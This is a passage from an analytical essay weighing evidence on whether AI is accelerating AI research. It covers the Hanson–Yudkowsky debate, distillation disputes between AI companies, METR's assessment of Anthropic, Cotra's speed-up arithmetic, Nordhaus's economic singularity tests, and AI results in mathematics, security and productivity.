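The methods above work best inside one organisation. If improvements don't also spread between competitors, one project could get far ahead of the others, which would affect how an intelligence explosion unfolds. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in December 2008.

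Yudkowsky expected AI systems to have great difficulty trading what they had learned. If two of them saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would be "written in a different language", even if they ran the same program. Sharing would be even harder between systems with different designs. He thought it would usually be easier for systems to share raw data and learn from it separately. He made an exception for closely related systems designed to trade with one another, and expected the difficulty to matter less for superintelligent ones.

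Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards. Commercial developers try much harder than academic visionaries to be compatible, because groups that share improvements tend to beat loners who start from nothing. He also thought that an AI system would need vast accumulated content, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and a clever design.

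In the comments, Yudkowsky used an analogy he called generally terrible, asking whether a growing baby gets raw data and the right architecture or data its parents have already processed. Hanson said that babies get raw data but also inherit a good sense of what to pay attention to, and that adults tell them a great deal. Yudkowsky replied that he pictured an AI system in much the same way, but with less built in at the start. Under a later post, he argued that even if no AI system got far ahead of the others, all of them together might still leave people behind. That seems right, and it means that sharing between rivals lowers the chance of a sudden takeover by one project but not the chance of an intelligence explosion.

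Yudkowsky was largely right about weights. McMahan's digit networks had the same design and learned the same task, but averaging their weights still failed when they had started from different random numbers. Language models, however, can share what they learn through text, which neither debater discussed much in this exchange. The dispute over Chinese companies' use of distillation is the best test so far of how much models can pass on this way.

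In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax held over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee, also in February, that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

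In September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) issued a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere, including American ones, use to let models learn from each other (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

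Nobody seriously disputes that some AI models are trained on other models' answers, a practice called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

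People disagree about how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's answers give a new model a very good start on reasoning, but that losing access to them wouldn't slow Chinese laboratories much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most computing power. This suggests that laboratories with less rely on other people's ideas, though they can also get those from published papers.

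The number of exchanges measures how much the companies asked, not how much their models improved. Many of the people making the strongest statements also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling chips to China, and it argues that, because of distillation, fast Chinese progress doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. A fair test of how much the American answers help would train the same model with and without them. If American companies cut off access completely, any slowdown in Chinese progress would also be evidence.

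But a cut-off might no longer isolate anyone. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, notes that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now strong enough to serve as teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling. If Kimi was trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic's accusation suggests, some of Claude's abilities may have passed to two of Anthropic's competitors, first Moonshot in China and then Thinking Machines in the United States.

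The episode mostly supports Hanson, since improvements are spreading between rivals even where the owner forbids it. Yudkowsky's point still holds in a weaker form, because rivals get examples and must still train their own models on them, which takes time and chips. MiniMax started questioning the new Claude model in less than a day, but it then had to collect the answers, select the useful ones and train on them. Reuters notes that the process can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. A company that improves its model can therefore expect to keep some of its lead for a while, whereas copies inside that company can have the whole improvement as soon as the file arrives.

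## Measurements inside AI companies

If AI systems are speeding up AI development, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build the best systems, because their staff can use new models before anyone else. Until recently, outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' own claims. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their internal figures, and Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine unreleased records.

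### Code and research led by Claude

The best-known figure is Claude's share of Anthropic's code. Anthropic counts the lines its staff merge into its codebase and traces each one to Claude where it can. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. An Anthropic securities filing, which Infobae reported in October, puts the share for September at over 90%.

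This share measures who typed the code, not how much faster the work went. By a similar count, compilers have for decades written nearly all the instructions that computers run, yet programmers still have plenty of work.

Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that under standard economic models the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

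Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would presumably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work.

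In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about a quarter of this work at Anthropic in August 2026. The share had been under 1% in February. The August figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

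That is a very steep rise for six months. But the figure measures a share of the work, and progress may depend mostly on the projects that people still lead.

### How well people judge their own speed

Another approach is to ask the staff. Cunningham and colleagues' model used a fourfold productivity gain from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, who compared their output with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted that the poll showed a speed-up of that size, and suggested that a third party question the staff instead. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, which had a small sample, offered coarse answer options and counted one missing answer as a no.

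METR had reason to be wary of such surveys because of a trial it ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR's summary, which the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown reproduces, the developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and outside experts had expected 38–39%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the developers believed AI had saved them about 20%.

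The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerns the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

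METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

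The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people willing to be in the control group. The first trial's finding about self-reports is more durable than its 19% figure. Skilled people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower, so a poll in which people report a large speed-up is weak evidence of how large the speed-up is.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

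METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, mostly avoids this problem by measuring how fast the models improve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR did not try itself. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

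METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Each point on this index corresponds to a roughly constant percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a faster rise in points suggests acceleration. But METR compared average rates before and after a single date. Progress could have shifted once to a faster steady pace, or it could still be speeding up, as a runaway loop would require.

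The interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, barely a change, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's index understated how good its earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, as are METR's own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

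Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a result that a program or a model can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't see some of the evidence for this judgement, because Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers.

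Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

These are good reasons for caution, but the hidden evidence does not seem to have made METR more sceptical. Anthropic's public risk report in August estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's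 July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why progress sped up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

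The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the Epoch index in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025.

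Reinforcement learning explains the public data about as well as AI assistance does. METR's finding about training compute may not rule it out, since a company could get more from reinforcement learning through better methods. If reinforcement learning caused a single change of pace, the new pace should hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024. But if AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models get better, unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the effect. Another year of scores would help decide between the two explanations.

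A third possibility is that most of the change was a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of later unreleased models make that much less likely. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The distinction matters because moving to a bigger kind of model gives a one-time gain, whereas a steeper slope might come from a feedback loop.

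### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculated in three steps how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first separates algorithms from computing power. Cotra treats overall capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original progress, they would have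 to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

The second step accounts for the computing power that experiments need. Cotra assumes that labour and this computing power are similarly important, so that research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With no extra computing power, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

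The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same speed-up in labour achieves less after a few months. The speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up may now be about tenfold.

This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team would duplicate some of its work. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic probably could not have sped up this much by hiring any number of people.

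The result is very sensitive to METR's figure, because the second step squares the algorithmic speed-up derived from it. The two examples here again assume that algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally. If overall progress has sped up by only 1.3 times, algorithms are improving 1.6 times as fast, and the speed-up in labour after two steps is about 2.6-fold. If overall progress is three times as fast, the labour speed-up is 25-fold. METR would not have been surprised by either overall speed-up.

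Cotra's range of 4 to 9 also depends on the square root, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, midway between the cases considered earlier. With an elasticity of 2, the range would become roughly 3 to 6. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could at most double, so faster researchers could not explain a threefold improvement in algorithms. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, experiments have held research back less than some economists feared.

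Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October. Voting with emoji reactions, they put the speed-up from the best internal model at about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and given the 2025 trial it probably deserves little weight. The calculation can't confirm that AI caused the acceleration either, because it assumes that AI did. It is more useful for showing what else must be true if METR's conclusion is right. A tenfold speed-up would be hard to reconcile with Naam's much lower estimate of the loop's strength.

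Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. However, the threshold is based on the fastest earlier rate, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as one reason its own figure could be too high.

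### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. A language model's first and longest stage of training, pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token in a text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51. Loss doesn't saturate as a benchmark does, because it has no fixed set of questions that a model can finish.

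OpenAI reported the prediction loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that sharing these results would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Pachocki thought the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

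In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before February and by about 17% a year afterwards. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after February than in the previous four years.

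Much of that contrast may come from slow progress in the earlier years. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI was widely believed to have failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could use the delayed work and the computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this account, ordinary human research could explain the sudden drop. That seems at least as likely as help from AI, though AI may also have helped to solve the problems.

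Loss also does not reflect a large part of how developers improve models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

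The reverse now seems to have happened as well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the Epoch index and another capability measure did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model that predicts text better may still gain less from reasoning at length. For now, whether OpenAI's progress has accelerated depends on the measure used. Until someone explains the difference, a sevenfold change in loss is not good evidence of anything like a sevenfold change in the growth of ability.

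### The work people still do

At Anthropic, people still decide which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

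Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, a task much like those AlphaEvolve performs. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

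Claude can also run a longer project if the goal is clear. Two researchers spent a week trying to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

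Anthropic has tried to measure judgement too. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview could therefore often improve on researchers' mistakes but rarely on their good decisions, and researchers do not know for certain during a session which kind of decision they are making.

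Anthropic estimates that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic implies that the work could still speed up tenfold if nothing else held it back. But Anthropic also says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, so setting the direction is not the only slow part. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR nevertheless found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't examine the reasons for that finding because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

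All these figures come from companies where people chose the goals and corrected mistakes throughout. They make it likely that AI is speeding up at least one company's progress on well-specified tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about how the loop would run without those people. A direct test, like the comparisons between improvers described earlier, would have an AI-run team and an ordinary team each develop a successor to the same model with the same computing power. If METR is right about what AI can't yet do alone, the AI-run team would currently do worse.

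## Measurements in science and the economy

Even a tenfold speed-up inside Anthropic would not show whether anything has changed elsewhere. Economists were looking for signs of such a change in national statistics before today's AI models existed, and several groups have recently begun counting discoveries too.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked how an approaching singularity would show up in economic data. He defined the singularity as the time when the economy starts growing by more than 20% a year.

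In Nordhaus's model, whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, meaning computers and software, and the other inputs to production. The mechanism doesn't require AI systems that design better ones. If the elasticity is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production, and growth accelerates because information capital also helps to produce more of itself. If it is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering, because people still need things that electronic output can't replace, such as Nordhaus's example of food.

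In one simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias that the rate of innovation is constant in this simulation. An economy could therefore reach Nordhaus's singularity without an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion could also happen without Nordhaus's singularity if AI systems can't replace much of what production needs.

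Nordhaus derived six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of them with newer data, last updated in July 2026:

| Test | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous (close to 1) | Not tracked |
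| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative (peaked in the 1950s) | No break |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Positive | Still rising |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Negative (slowly falling) | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive | Still rising |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up in other industries | Present | Negative | Not tracked |

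Even the positive results suggested that the singularity was far off. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, rapid growth becomes obvious once that share passes 80%, which at this pace would happen around 2100. In the version of the paper published in 2021, Nordhaus also concluded that the singularity was not near.

The negative results seem more informative than the dates. To get a date, Nordhaus extended a straight line, which assumes away the acceleration that the tests are supposed to detect. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the tests use a small set of fairly short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions. Stanford dropped the fourth test because even its direction is unclear. Capital might rise relative to output if machines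 accumulate before they produce much, but it could fall in a fully automated economy if each machine produces more and more.

Stanford added other indicators, making twelve in all. It rates two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets, had both been rising for years. Stanford compares recent values with those expected if each indicator had stayed at its 2010 level, so the continuation of an existing trend can count as strong evidence. This method may be reasonable for detecting a slow transformation, but a continuing trend isn't evidence of a break. The direct measures of growth (output, output per hour and overall productivity) all look normal.

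Real interest rates could move early, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and would demand a higher return. Rates are somewhat high by past standards, which Stanford counts as mild evidence, though heavy government borrowing could also raise them.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics has changed far more visibly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 were solved in each period. Thirty-two were solved in about six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four.

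An older estimate suggests how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half are resolved every hundred years. At that rate, a hundred open problems would yield about 21 solutions in 34 years, which is roughly consistent with djbinder's count for 1992 to 2025. In six months they would yield about a third of one solution, and the 2026 figure is about ninety times that. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort its estimate, but it is hard to think of one that would account for a factor of ninety.

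Counting mentions measures fame, which isn't the same as importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models judge which of two matters more. That method has obvious weaknesses too, but the wave of AI solutions also appears in its list. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that a single OpenAI release in October included proofs for 90 of the 500. Counterexamples, which can be easier than general proofs, made up only 21% of the October results. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter for human solutions over the past decade.

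The successes came from a large number of attempts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and released results on 372 of them. About 63% of these results were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. On average, a result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom, who keeps a website of Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%) with a budget of $300 a problem.

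So attempts that use few resources still fail on most hard problems. This doesn't explain away djbinder's comparison, though, because the figures for earlier decades also count only the successes of many mathematicians, whose attempts mostly failed.

The new rate may not last. At this pace, a list of a hundred problems would run out in about another year, and the remaining ones are presumably harder. Unless AI systems can also pose and solve the questions that come next, 2026 will look more like a one-time burst of solutions to existing problems than the start of a faster period in mathematics.

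Practical effects have been slight so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The old method's running time includes a factor of log *n* for a signal with *n* points, and the new one raises that factor to a power that Aaronson writes as 0.9999999999999. For a billion points, the change in the formula would save less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson thinks that complaints about this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all the papers would find uses for some of them, though that could take a long time if people have to understand the ideas themselves.

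### Software flaws, algorithms and laboratory science

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in slope in every public data series its researchers could find. It found a sharp acceleration in computer security, a likely one in mathematics (most of the results above came later), and no clear one in algorithms.

Reports of security flaws rose in all four of the projects METR examined. cURL transfers data between computers, and OpenSSL encrypts internet connections:

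| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | About 2.5 times |

AI's role is well documented for OpenSSL, where METR confirmed it for 18 of the 39 flaws. At Microsoft, only 1.3% of the reports mention AI. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by notable organisations in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

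Some of the increase may just reflect people now spending more money on the search for flaws. The number of flaws known to have been used in attacks rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all published flaws. However, attacks often come months or years after publication. Each program also contains a limited number of flaws. Finding them faster is useful but doesn't make the next one easier to find, so this kind of discovery has little to do with a feedback loop.

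Algorithms matter much more to a self-improvement loop, because better ones make AI cheaper to train and run. METR tracked seven measures of progress over time, including the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard, the speed of a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and its progress shows no sign of speeding up. AI systems set some recent records in training small models, but the improvements weren't unusually large.

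METR found this puzzling, since researchers had reported that AI could improve algorithms quickly and cheaply. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. That would fit its later finding of faster progress at Anthropic, but secrecy can't explain why progress on Stockfish hasn't sped up. Perhaps few people have used expensive AI systems to improve chess programs. Or perhaps human experts have already found most of the easy improvements in long-running public contests, in which case AI may help more with new problems.

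Most sciences have no proof checker or automatic score for judging results. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

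The seven-hour figure may be unreliable, given how badly the programmers in METR's 2025 trial judged their own speed. Scientists can probably judge more accurately whether their backlog of untested ideas is growing. A laboratory that can run only 20 experiments a year won't run more because a system suggests 200 good ones instead of 40, though it may choose better ones. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes scenarios by Alex Imas and others in which AI takes over all the non-physical work of research. Output rises fifteenfold in computer science and statistics, but only doubles in some other fields.

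### Productivity, adoption and physical supply

American businesses produced 2.1% more per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This growth was at the low end of the range for the past two years and far slower than a singularity would imply.

Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed even to ordinary growth. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics inferred that AI was making "a large contribution" because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell (Fortune, February 2026). But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed spare workers after a disruption. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in total output had barely changed, while growth in hours worked had slowed by about 1.3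 percentage points a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity has been small. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Given how little AI is used, one would expect its effect on productivity statistics to be small. Fortune reported in December, from Census Bureau figures, that about a quarter of American businesses use AI. Carollo and colleagues add that most firms use it lightly or not at all. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put the share of working hours that involve generative AI at 5.7% in mid-2025. If people got 30% more done in those hours, total output would rise by 1.7%, which is less than productivity grows in an ordinary year and would be hard to detect. Hours of use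 have presumably grown since then, and the newest systems can do longer tasks, but the latest productivity figures show no sign of a jump.

Physical supply also limits how fast AI can spread. The International Energy Agency projected in November that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, compared with about 485 in 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the projection, slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back faster growth. Planned data centres in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia need far more power than the local grids can supply, so companies won't build all of them. Carollo and colleagues found that prices for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres had risen.

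Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. This is still extremely fast for an industry that makes physical goods, but it means that a company with a much better model can't immediately run enough copies for everyone. It also means that the slower feedback loops through chips and factories have not yet sped up.

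### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the later work of turning those methods into products, getting people to use them, and reorganising firms around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they replaced each steam engine with a single motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings and workflows around many small motors.

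Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals adopted. It missed about two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to test new tools slowly, even those that do well on benchmarks.

The mathematics results don't contradict this part of the essay, because mathematics has almost none of these obstacles. A wrong proof doesn't harm patients, a correct one doesn't need a regulator's approval, and a computer can often check it. The results are a stronger challenge to the essay's claims about what AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that human limits are severe enough for AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess, in relatively few real cognitive tasks. Theorem proving looked unlikely to be another such task, but it now seems to be one. A defender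 could fairly reply that theorem proving, like chess, has exact rules and definite results, but the same is true of much programming, and therefore of part of AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor had clarified their view before these results. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they wrote that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that for most of a year after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried them on a given day. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. Both sides agreed that AI systems would soon saturate most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that a strong enough form of general AI, if it came within a decade, would not be a normal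 technology.

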